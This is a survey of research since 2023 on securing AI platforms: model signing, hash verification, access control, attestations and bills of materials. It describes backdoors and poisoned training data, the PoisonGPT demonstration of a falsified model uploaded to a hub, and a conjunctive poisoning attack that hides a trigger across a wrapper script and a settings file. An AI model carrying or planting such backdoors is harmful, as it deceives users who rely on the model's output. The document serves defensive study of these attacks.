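# Assuring the security of AI platforms: research since 2023 on model verification, access control and monitoring

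## AI platforms and the security research of 2023

An AI platform is the shared infrastructure on which organisations train, store, share and run machine-learning models. It includes data centres with specialised chips, the software that divides those chips among customers, and model hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face where developers upload and download models and datasets. Many unrelated users depend on one platform, so an attacker who gains control of it may reach all of them. In 2023 a standards body, a large technology company, a research institute and about two dozen government agencies published proposals for protecting AI models and the infrastructure they run on. Much of the content of these proposals came from ordinary software security.

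ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, describes a platform in three layers. The bottom layer is hardware, which includes general processors, the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that do most of the arithmetic in AI, memory, disks and network cards. The middle layer is basic software such as the operating system, drivers and the virtualisation tools that let several customers, or tenants, share one machine. The top layer holds deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch, along with management tools. ETSI wrote with data centres and edge computing in mind. Its definition centres on running models, so it only loosely fits a hub, whose main business is passing models from one party to another.

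### One model's path through a platform

Suppose a company trains a language model and publishes it on a hub, and a hospital then downloads it and runs it on rented servers.

The company starts with data. An attacker who gains access to the storage can copy the dataset, or alter it so that the finished model performs badly or contains a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker chose. The attacker can also cause these faults without changing the real dataset, by inserting a forged one into the training system. ETSI lists test data as a separate target because someone who tampers with it can hide a serious fault until after release.

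During training, the script that directs the run also becomes valuable because it contains design choices such as the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. A thief who copies the script saves a good deal of research, and someone who alters it can make the run longer and more expensive. An attacker can also stop the run by depriving it of computing resources or inducing faults in the accelerators. Unless the platform has saved intermediate states, the company then has to start again. On shared hardware, the attacker may be a paying customer. ETSI's list includes tenants who use their own legitimate virtual machines to reach a neighbour's.

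Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that a thief who gets the whole file has "the entire neural network". An intruder can copy stored weights, change some of the values, or delete them and destroy the investment. An attacker may also recover a file that the owner did not erase properly.

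The company then uploads the model to the hub, usually as a set of files: weights, configuration, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model reads, and sometimes code. An attacker can alter any of these files, called model artefacts, or upload a counterfeit of the whole model. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a risk assessment for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a July 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT. Researchers at the company Mithril Security modified an open-source language model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anybody could have downloaded it.

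A hospital that downloads a model puts its own machines at risk. Developers often save weights as pickle files, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so a malicious file can take over the computer before anyone uses the model. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the British and American cyber security agencies NCSC and CISA, therefore treats downloaded weights like untrusted third-party code and calls for scanning and isolation.

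The hospital may then convert the model to another file format or to lower numerical precision (quantisation) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The conversion program reads every weight and writes a new file. Whoever controls that program can copy the model, change it, or run other code with the program's permissions. ETSI's threat list covers this step only in general terms, as tampering with the platform's software.

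Once the model is in service, its inputs and outputs cross a network, where an eavesdropper may read them. For a hospital, these could include patient details. The weights are now in memory, so an intruder with enough privileges can copy or change them there even if the hospital encrypts its disks. An attacker can also steal the model without breaking in, by querying it through its ordinary interface and using the answers to build a working copy. DSIT lists this as model stealing. ETSI also names the system clock as a target. An intruder who tampers with it puts the log entries out of order, which makes the intrusion hard to reconstruct.

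### Hashes, signatures and assurance

Almost every proposal for protecting model files uses two cryptographic tools. The simpler one is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function *H* such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight gives a completely different number. The company publishes *H(f)* for its model file *f*. The hospital receives a file *g*, computes *H(g)* and compares it with *H(f)*. If they match, *g* is practically certain to be identical to *f*.

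An attacker who can replace the model on the hub can probably also replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature makes this attack harder. The company signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. The attacker then has to steal the private key or trick the hospital into trusting the wrong public key.

Neither tool can establish whether the weights were harmless to begin with. Mithril's researchers could have signed their altered model, and the signature would have verified. Converting a model to another format also changes its hash, so the new file will not match the company's original even when the conversion was honest, and somebody else has to vouch for the result.

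How much protection a measure gives depends on the threat model, which specifies the attackers to defend against. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, includes in the threat model the adversary's motives, knowledge and level of access, and the damage the adversary could do. Disk encryption protects against a thief who takes the disk but does little against an administrator who can read the machine's memory. ETSI's baseline excludes attackers who physically destroy the platform and those who gain complete control of it by physical means or by deceiving staff. The second kind of attack is not unusual, and a platform could follow every baseline recommendation and still fall to it.

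Security assurance is evidence that a system meets its security requirements, as distinct from the measures that protect it. The publications of 2023 offer many measures but rather little assurance. For example, restricting who may edit a platform's logs is a measure, but it doesn't show an auditor that nobody has edited them. To provide that evidence, ETSI suggests a Merkle tree, in which the platform hashes each log entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains. An auditor who holds an earlier copy of that value can detect any later change to the entries beneath it, though the evidence covers only the events that the platform recorded. Similarly, secure boot is a measure that stops a machine from starting altered software, while remote attestation provides assurance by giving an outsider a hardware-signed statement of what software is running.

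### The proposals of 2023

ETSI's framework came first, in February, and gives the most detail on technical mechanisms. It lists 16 threats to the platform itself and 21 to the assets on it, eight of which concern the model. ETSI set seven groups of baseline capabilities against the platform threats, ranging from access control and system hardening to audit and recovery. Some are very concrete, such as disabling the debugging ports after manufacture, forbidding remote login to the unrestricted root account, and keeping the management network separate from the one that carries users' data. ETSI matched six of the groups to numbered threats, and together they address all but the two excluded attackers. For each of the six, ETSI asserted that the methods "can significantly reduce the risk" but gave no measurements, so the mapping is a design argument supported only by its reasoning.

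The framework also separates security functions, which the platform runs automatically, from security services, which users have to call. Model encryption is a service, so a model is encrypted only if its owner calls for it. ETSI wanted each tenant to hold its own keys, with an option to tie decryption to a designated accelerator so that a stolen copy could not be decrypted on other hardware.

Google's proposal was broader and much less specific. It released the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on 8 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). Google described SAIF as conceptual and built it around six elements: extend existing security foundations to AI, bring AI into threat detection and response, automate defences, make controls consistent across platforms, adjust those controls through constant testing, and assess risk in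 the context of the whole business process. SAIF was meant to address model theft, poisoned training data, prompt injection (malicious instructions placed in a model's input) and the extraction of confidential training data. Google said it drew on its software supply-chain work, especially Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework it had helped to launch for protecting software on its way from source code to user. SAIF gave security managers a way to organise their work, but an auditor could not have used it to decide whether a given platform was secure, because the six elements included no pass-or-fail criteria.

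In October 2023 RAND, an American research institute, published an interim report on protecting model weights, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and three colleagues. The final report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, replaced it in 2024. It covers 38 attack vectors and, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, sets out five security levels matched to increasingly capable attackers. VentureBeat reported that a White House order of autumn 2023 required developers of powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

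The multi-government guidelines followed on 27 November. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work, and 21 other agencies and ministries took part. NCSC announced that 17 other countries had endorsed the guidelines. The acknowledgements list 17 contributing organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, RAND, the Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two Stanford centres.

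The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. For model files, NCSC and CISA ask developers to record hashes or signatures in the model's documentation, to track the origin of components with schemes such as SLSA, and to be able to restore a known good state after a compromise. They also say that a component's provider should be responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the component's risks. The provider should warn them of any risk it cannot remove. In the hospital's case, this puts much of the burden on the company that published the model. It leaves open what happens when the publisher is anonymous, as publishers on a hub can be.

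### What the 2024 reviews found missing

DSIT commissioned three studies of the field, which appeared in 2024. The study by Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, at Queen's University Belfast, gives the best picture of who was publishing. They selected 415 documents from roughly 18,000, covering 2013 to 2023, and 323 of the 415 were academic papers. The University of Illinois led with 17 papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 15, the University of California, Tsinghua and Zhejiang with 14 each, and MIT with 12. Among companies, Google had 14, IBM 10 and Microsoft 9.

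Most of these groups study attacks on models, by poisoned data or deceptive inputs, and defences against them. This is partly because the search terms included backdoors, model extraction and differential privacy, but not signing, attestation or access control. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to who was doing research on platforms.

The Belfast team mainly criticised the academic papers as unrealistic. About 60% of the papers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and 25% assumed one who could easily interfere with training. The team found no evaluation of a defence in real-world use and no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions. The criticism about full knowledge applies less to hubs, where an attacker can download the same weights as everybody else. The team also found that academic research had mostly overlooked deployment and monitoring, and this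 criticism seems fair.

*Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) collected 45 distinct recommendations from 67 publications. Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and runs Mindgard, an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in the gaps he describes, though his counts are easy to check. He found 23 reported attacks or demonstrations against AI systems in production, of which fewer than 30% (six at most) were actual security incidents. Only two of the reports examined whether the countermeasures worked in a production system, and the evidence for most technical recommendations came from laboratories.

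Garraghan also found that the major frameworks draw on a narrow set of sources and in several instances cite one another. The 2023 proposals support this finding, since Google and RAND both contributed to the November guidelines. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. Garraghan lists eleven sources each for detecting adversarial inputs and for hardening models against them, but only the American non-profit MITRE for code signing and for verifying that a model file has not changed since its creation.

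He also complained that the literature often says what to do but seldom how. His method weakens this complaint slightly, because he excluded documents from standards bodies and so missed ETSI's framework, which sets out components, interfaces and procedures at length. Still, practitioners seem to have shared the complaint. The British government received 123 responses when it consulted on a code of practice for AI security. According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the main feedback was that respondents wanted more guidance on implementation, and the government added an implementation guide.

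Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University produced the third study, the risk assessment that described PoisonGPT. The researchers identified 72 risk assessments and 28 government or industry publications. Of these, 22 discussed the collection and preparation of data and only 7 dealt with distribution and maintenance, the stages at which a model passes through a hub to someone else. In response, the researchers compiled a catalogue that pairs each vulnerability with the way an attacker would exploit it. They chose not to rank the entries because they thought any ranking would be subjective, so the catalogue does not help a platform owner with a limited budget decide what to fix first. In interviews with five Grant Thornton clients, some did not know that their organisation used AI, and the others knew of the risks but had nobody able to assess them.

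### Later versions

Most of the 2023 proposals now have successors or additions. Google gave the data behind SAIF's risk map to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), and in October 2025 extended the framework to AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. SAIF 2.0 requires agents to have identifiable human controllers, limited powers and observable actions, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. RAND's earlier work dealt with model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers design know-how, which is harder to protect and can be given away in a short conversation. The November guidelines appear unchanged, though newer advice now supplements them. It includes guidance on agents from the agencies of five countries, which Edwards (2026) reported in May in *US,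 Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

ETSI made the largest revision. Its *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) makes much of the 2023 advice binding by changing "should" to "shall", and adds a model bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model. It leaves the 2023 threat analysis unchanged, although ETSI had warned in 2023 that the list was not exhaustive and that new threats could emerge. The firmer wording is also uneven, since a conforming platform "shall" check the integrity of its own software when it starts but still only "should" support verifying a model's integrity before using it.

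## Signing a model and checking the signature

People who downloaded a model in 2023 rarely had a signature to check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compares Hugging Face with three registries of ordinary software. In the paper's sample of models, developers made 2.02 million commits (saved sets of changes) that year and signed about 1,240 of them, or one in 1,600. Only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a registry of Java packages that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed.

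Signing rates followed the registries' rules and did not change in response to well-known attacks such as SolarWinds or new government and industry standards. Good tools improved the quality of signatures. Docker Hub's tool prevents anyone from uploading a faulty signature, so every signature there was valid, although developers had signed only 1.0% of versions. These are correlations among four registries that differ in many other ways, but the requirement to sign is the obvious explanation for a gap as wide as Maven's. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them with the researchers, so they had to rely on the site's own "verified" label, which is only useful to people who trust the site.

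*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on an industry meeting held in September 2024, records a participant's view that confirming a downloaded model's author was still an open problem. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common method. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stable version of the group's signing tool came out in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the file format in June. The tool builds on Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argued for this use of Sigstore on the grounds that attackers had already exploited some of the weaknesses in how people share open models.

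### How a publisher signs

Suppose a model consists of three files: weights, a configuration and a tokenizer. The tool hashes each file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash. The manifest's layout has to be fixed because a signature covers exact bytes, so the same list in a different order would need a different signature.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, advises against signing each file separately. Users would have to fetch and check several signatures, and somebody could combine files from different releases, such as the weights from one and the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still verify. A single signature over the manifest lets users check that the files belong together. It also lets a user who needs only one of several formats check just the files for that format.

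Next, the tool puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, and places the statement in an envelope with the signature. It adds whatever else a verifier needs, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one small file beside the model. The method does not change the model files, so it works with any file format.

A signature is only useful if people know whose key made it. The publisher can use a key that it keeps for years, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool's documentation, shows how to generate one. But long-lived keys can leak, letting a thief sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore instead uses a new key each time. The signer logs in to an identity provider, such as an employer's login service, which issues a token that identifies the signer. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that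 ties the new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the identity can belong to a person or an automated training job.

The last step is to record the signature and certificate in a public log. By the time most users download the model, the certificate will have expired, and the log entry lets them confirm that the signer used it while it was valid. The log also makes misuse visible, so a company can detect a rogue insider releasing models under its name if somebody is watching the log. Sigstore presents this as a way to stop such releases, but the insider can still make them.

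### One altered file

The user first decides whose signature to accept. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. The tool then checks the certificate and the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the hashes with those listed in the manifest.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the hub and changed one setting in the configuration. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the comparison looks like this:

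| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| Configuration | 27ae | d503 |
| Tokenizer | b964 | b964 |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the attacker has not changed it. The configuration's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so verification fails for the whole model.

The attacker might then write d503 into the manifest. All three files would match the manifest, but the signature no longer would. If the attacker signs the new manifest with their own key, the signature is valid again and only the identity check fails, because the certificate names someone other than IBM. A user who checks the signature without specifying who the signer should be would accept the forgery.

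The verifier needs further rules to stop other attacks. The attacker could leave the three files alone and add a fourth that contains code. Every hash on the list would still match, so the verifier also has to reject files that are not on it. The attacker could also delete the signature, which works against anyone who still accepts unsigned models. Finally, the attacker could replace the model with an older release that IBM signed. The older release would pass every check, even if it has a serious flaw that IBM has since fixed.

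CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model holds only for users who check the signature and who got the expected identity or key from somewhere other than the hub. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate all from the company's NGC catalogue. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could therefore supply a forged model and a matching forged certificate. Users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change, but first-time users would have nothing to compare it with.

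A valid signature proves only a model's origin and integrity, and CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, since an insider could alter it in between. This leaves less opportunity for tampering but does not prevent sabotage during training. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite the case of a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models.

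Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a benchmark. The signature again shows who made the statement, not whether it is true. If a statement turns out to be false, CoSAI recommends that users trust its author less in future.

### Hashing very large models

To verify a model, a computer has to read and hash every byte of it. At 2 GB per second, a 1 TB model takes 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Verifying 100 copies on separate machines uses nearly 14 hours of machine time in total. Splitting the files among eight processors that each hash 2 GB per second would reduce the time for one copy to about 63 seconds, provided that the storage can deliver 16 GB per second.

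Actual speeds can be much lower. Gan and Ghodsi, at Purdue University, timed the hashing of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 GB. It took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. At that rate, 1 TB would take about 50 minutes. Using the CPU is also a problem in systems that load weights directly from storage into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), because the weights don't pass through the CPU.

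Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU after they have loaded. A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of small tasks at once, but an ordinary hash function must finish each block of a file before it can start the next. Sentry therefore uses two other constructions.

The first is the Merkle tree, which ETSI had suggested for protecting logs. Sentry builds the tree from 8,192-byte blocks of weights, which the GPU can hash independently. GPT2-XL has roughly a million blocks, so combining their hashes in pairs takes about 20 rounds.

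The second is the lattice hash, which adds the block hashes together. For blocks *M*₁ to *M*ₙ,

*L* = *h*(1, *M*₁) + *h*(2, *M*₂) + … + *h*(*n*, *M*ₙ).

Each *h* is a row of 32 numbers. Sentry adds the rows column by column and keeps only the remainder of each sum after dividing by 2¹⁶. It hashes each block together with its position because otherwise an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the total.

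A toy version with one column and remainders after division by 16 shows the advantage. If three blocks hash to 9, 14 and 5, the total is 28, which leaves a remainder of 12. If the second block changes and now hashes to 3, the new total is 12 − 14 + 3 = 1, found without rehashing the other two blocks. Updating the total this way suits fine-tuning, which often changes only some of a model's layers. It also suits training data, because programs usually shuffle the data and the order of addition does not matter. Sentry keeps a running total for each data supplier. On a set of small images, authentication took 13% of the data-loading time, compared with 41% when the main processor did the hashing.

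Sums carry a risk because an attacker who can vary many blocks may be able to search for a combination that gives the right total. Designers usually guard against this with an output much longer than Sentry's 64 bytes. Gan and Ghodsi tested the speed of their version but not its resistance to such a search.

On one workstation GPU, the fastest tree version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor. The top figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hash function that is slow on ordinary processors. With the more common SHA-256, for which those processors have special instructions, it was at most 30 times as fast, or 52 times on a data-centre GPU. The lattice hash was up to 500 times as fast as a version that Gan and Ghodsi wrote for the main processor. These comparisons overstate Sentry's advantage somewhat, because the baseline hashed the model sequentially on a 64-core machine,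 although the OpenSSF approach allows parallel hashing. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

Memory is not much of an obstacle, since the fastest version needed only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL. A simpler version that first copied the layers together needed an extra 8.6 GB. A more practical difficulty is that Sentry hashes the layers in memory, not the files on disk, so a publisher would have to sign these hashes as well as the usual manifest. The configuration and tokenizer would still need their own check.

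Large models may also have several signers, such as a data supplier, a developer and an auditor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that verification time grows in proportion to the number of signers, and that some production models have dozens of contributors. Verification would be slow if each signer covered different files, but if they all sign the same manifest, the computer hashes the model once and each further signature adds very little time. Sentry checked 128 signatures in 128 milliseconds.

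### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. IBM signs Granite models but describes the feature as experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs models automatically. Authors upload models as usual, and the site signs them using the identity of the uploader's account. Kaggle then checks the signature and displays the result. This removes nearly all the work for authors, which matters because Schorlemmer and colleagues found that the first signature is the hardest, since developers who had signed once tended to continue.

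Having a registry sign on an author's behalf is convenient, but users then cannot detect changes that the registry made before signing. On Kaggle the hub also vouches for the uploader's identity, so an attacker who took it over might be able to sign as any of its users. The public log would record those signatures, but an author would have to check the log to find them. Authors can avoid this dependence on the hub by signing the model at the end of training and uploading the signature with it.

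There is much less evidence about who verifies signatures. NVIDIA and IBM publish the commands for verifying them but no figures on how many people run those commands. Red Hat, a software company, sells a product that can check signatures when a service starts. Its *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how to verify with either the public log or an ordinary key. Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification was still manual in July 2026 for models that a serving platform downloads by itself.

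### Enforcement when a model is served

CoSAI advises users to verify a model immediately after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. Large platforms have to automate these checks, and Kliukovkin's study shows why existing tools often miss the model.

Kubernetes runs software across many machines, starting each program from a container image, a package that holds the program and everything it needs. An administrator can have Kubernetes check an image's signature before the program starts. But KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes, normally keeps the weights out of the image. A program called the storage initializer downloads them during startup, after Kubernetes has finished its checks. If an attacker has replaced the file in storage, the service starts with the attacker's weights.

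One solution is to package the model as a container image too, so that the existing checks can cover it. Kliukovkin wrote a feature for this, which KServe has adopted. Companies may switch to it for speed alone. With a 140 GB model already stored on the machine, a new copy of the service was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when it had to download the model again. However, the first start took about twice as long as a plain download. Current signature checkers also need extra configuration to detect models packaged this way.

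For models that stay in ordinary storage, Kliukovkin has proposed that the storage initializer check them, since it is the only part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte. An administrator would specify the expected hash, the expected signer or both. In strict mode, the service would not start after any failure, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. A missing signature has to count as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. Such an attacker could therefore keep the service from starting, which Kliukovkin considers the better outcome. A milder mode would start the service and report the problem. He intends it only for a transition period and says it gives no protection.

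The proposal partly addresses the old-release attack. A rule that accepts anything signed by a given publisher would also accept the publisher's older models, or a different model, so Kliukovkin proposes that the rule name the model and, where possible, the version. How to make sure that a version is the latest remains an open question.

Another program that shares the service's storage could also change the weights after the initializer has checked them, and the initializer does not run again if only the main program restarts. The design gives the model server read-only access and otherwise relies on the administrator to keep untrusted programs away.

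Kliukovkin measured what the hashing would cost with test files of 14 GB and 140 GB:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time. Hashing the larger file afterwards added 53.4%, because the machine had to read it from disk a second time. The processor could keep up during the download because the larger file arrived at only about 63 MB per second. On much faster storage, hashing could become the bottleneck, and Sentry's approach would then be more useful. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, which can involve contacting Sigstore's servers. In July 2026 KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

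### Signing only some of the files

Organisations sometimes sign a model's weights but not the smaller files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show how an attacker can exploit these unsigned files. They left the weights unchanged and altered two text files. One was a wrapper script that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer. The other held settings that the wrapper reads.

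The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper. In the settings file, they put a hash of the wrapper and a code computed from the marker with a secret key. When the wrapper runs, it recomputes the hash and the code. If both match the stored values, it changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Neither file looks suspicious on its own, so a scanner that inspects them one at a time can miss the connection. In the experiments the change was harmless, usually an added banner or disclaimer.

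The attack worked with all 15 models that Arif and colleagues tried, as expected, since the wrapper acts after the model has finished. Ordinary tests might not reveal it. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The researchers also uploaded a working example to Hugging Face, where it triggered no security warning.

On the five models in the main experiment, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when only the weights or packages were signed. There is no obvious reason for signing the weights to reduce the rate, since the signature does not cover the wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% to how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the output. The drop is therefore poor evidence that partial signing helps.

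If the publisher signs the wrapper and settings along with the weights, and the user verifies all of them before running the model, any later change to these files causes a mismatch. Arif and colleagues argue this from the design and did not test it, but the argument is sound for files that an outsider has altered. Signing does not help if the publisher is the attacker. In their scenario, a malicious developer re-uploads the whole bundle under a new account and could sign that too, so the user still has to check the signer's identity.

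The OpenSSF manifest can cover every file in a model's directory, but users can easily leave gaps because the tool lets them exclude paths. An attacker could freely change any excluded file that the model loads. IBM's instructions reasonably exclude two items that belong to the version-control system. A wrapper that comes from a different repository needs its own signature. Hugging Face's commit signatures can also leave gaps, because each one covers a single set of changes and a model's history can mix signed and unsigned commits.

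The signature does not cover files that other people make later. Many users run a quantised copy of a model, and Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature on the original weights cannot show that the copy is faithful to them.

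## Recording and reproducing how a model was made

A signature identifies a model's publisher but not the data, code or machines used to make the model. A build attestation is a signed statement that lists a process's inputs, steps and environment, along with the hash of the file it produced. The idea comes from ordinary software, where SLSA uses in-toto statements to record how developers built a program. Gan and Ghodsi note that Google's Model Transparency project proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for machine learning too.

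### What goes into the record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer should record about a training run. This includes the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the training scripts, the exact versions of the software libraries, and the settings, including random seeds. The developer should also record the type of accelerator and its drivers, the start and end times, and the hashes of the log and the output files. The attestation contains the finished model's hash, so attaching it to a different model would cause a mismatch.

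Tan and colleagues add claims about the release, such as the file format, whether the package contains code, and what a scanner found. Before a model enters a trusted system, a checking program reads all the claims and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads a model from a hub. Its file format can run code and no signer is named, so the program quarantines it until somebody converts the file or supplies the missing evidence. They published a plan for testing this design but no measurements.

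A truthful attestation can include a dataset's hash, which identifies the dataset the developer used but does not show whether an attacker had poisoned it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such records as proof that a system is safe.

### Following the chain from dataset to model

Suppose a company cleans a dataset, trains a model on it, and then fine-tunes the model on medical text. Each step produces its own attestation. With invented hashes, the three look like this:

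| Step | Inputs | Output | Hash of the previous attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Raw data 51d0 | Clean data 7be2 | None |
| Training | Clean data 7be2, script 06c4 | Model 8c1f | a91b |
| Fine-tuning | Model 8c1f, medical text 3e77 | Model f2d8 | 5c60 |

A hospital that downloads the final model hashes it, gets f2d8, and looks for the attestation that lists f2d8 as its output. That attestation leads back to model 8c1f, and the training attestation leads back to the clean data. At each step the hospital checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is the one it expected.

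If somebody swaps the cleaned data in storage before training, the training attestation will list an input that the cleaning step never produced. The attacker cannot edit the cleaning attestation to match without the key that signed it. Once training has finished, even the holder of that key cannot rewrite the cleaning attestation unnoticed, because the training attestation contains the hash of the original version.

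The chain is reliable only if its signers are honest. A developer that signs its own records can list a harmless dataset and train on a different one, so researchers have looked for other people or systems to do the signing.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel Labs that runs each step inside a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields running code from the machine's operator. A program running beside the training job hashes every input and output, records the software environment, signs the result with a key that the protected environment generates, and sends this attestation to a public log. A verification service then checks the signatures, compares the hashes with known good values, checks the hardware's evidence about the software, and traces the chain of attestations back as far as the user's policy requires.

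Atlas treats the cloud provider, the hub and the developer as possible attackers. The user still has to trust the processor's maker, the log's operator and the verification service. In the prototype, however, the verification code runs inside the same program that collects the records on the provider's side, so a real deployment would have to separate the two. Limited protection of the GPU is a bigger gap, because most of the training of large models happens there. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues leave fuller coverage of the GPU itself to newer hardware.

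In the reported preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The cases were small: fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a model that ranks search results.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a program. An AI bill of materials extends that list to datasets, base models, training settings and hardware. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. An inventory is only a declaration, not evidence, until somebody with direct knowledge of the training signs it and ties it to the files by their hashes.

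In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory designed an inventory with ten categories of information and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models and the laboratory's own AI platform. Many entries relied on the publisher's statements, which nobody could check, and other questions had no published answer. Filling in the forms by hand took too much work to continue at scale. The team also concluded that the inventory did not show how an attacker could exploit the model.

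*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses unverifiable entries by having the training platform write the inventory. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform runs the training and hashes the inputs and outputs itself, so the developer has no opportunity to misreport which files were used. It also records the software environment and signs both a CycloneDX inventory and an in-toto attestation.

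This works only because developers cannot run their own code, which could falsify the record. The Ghent University prototype therefore accepts only a few fixed kinds of TensorFlow training jobs, which most developers of new models would find too restrictive. Users must also trust the platform completely, since one key signs everything. A poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass. The platform also does not yet link one inventory to the next, so a verifier cannot follow a model through several rounds of training.

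Writing each inventory took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, which was 3% of the shortest training run (13 seconds) and 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds). The test did not vary the size of the files. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so a very large model would need much more than half a second.

Nathanson and colleagues instead built AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), which tests the finished model. It has 41 fields for evidence such as file hashes and the results of attempts to load the model and probe its behaviour. In a trial on a 20-billion-parameter model, AIRS blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the team had changed a single byte. These checks are useful, but they don't show how the model was trained.

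A probe for signs that test questions had leaked into the training data did much worse. On only 30 items, it scored 0.646, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team recommends using it only to decide what to examine further.

| System | What it records | Whom the verifier must trust | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Inputs, outputs and software at every step, with links between steps | Processor maker, log operator, verification service | Under 8% of training time |
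| AIBoMGen | Inputs, outputs, settings and software for one training job | Training platform and its signing key | 0.35–0.39 seconds per job |
| AIRS | Hashes, formats and test results for the finished model | Whoever runs the scan, and the publisher for claims about origin | No figure |

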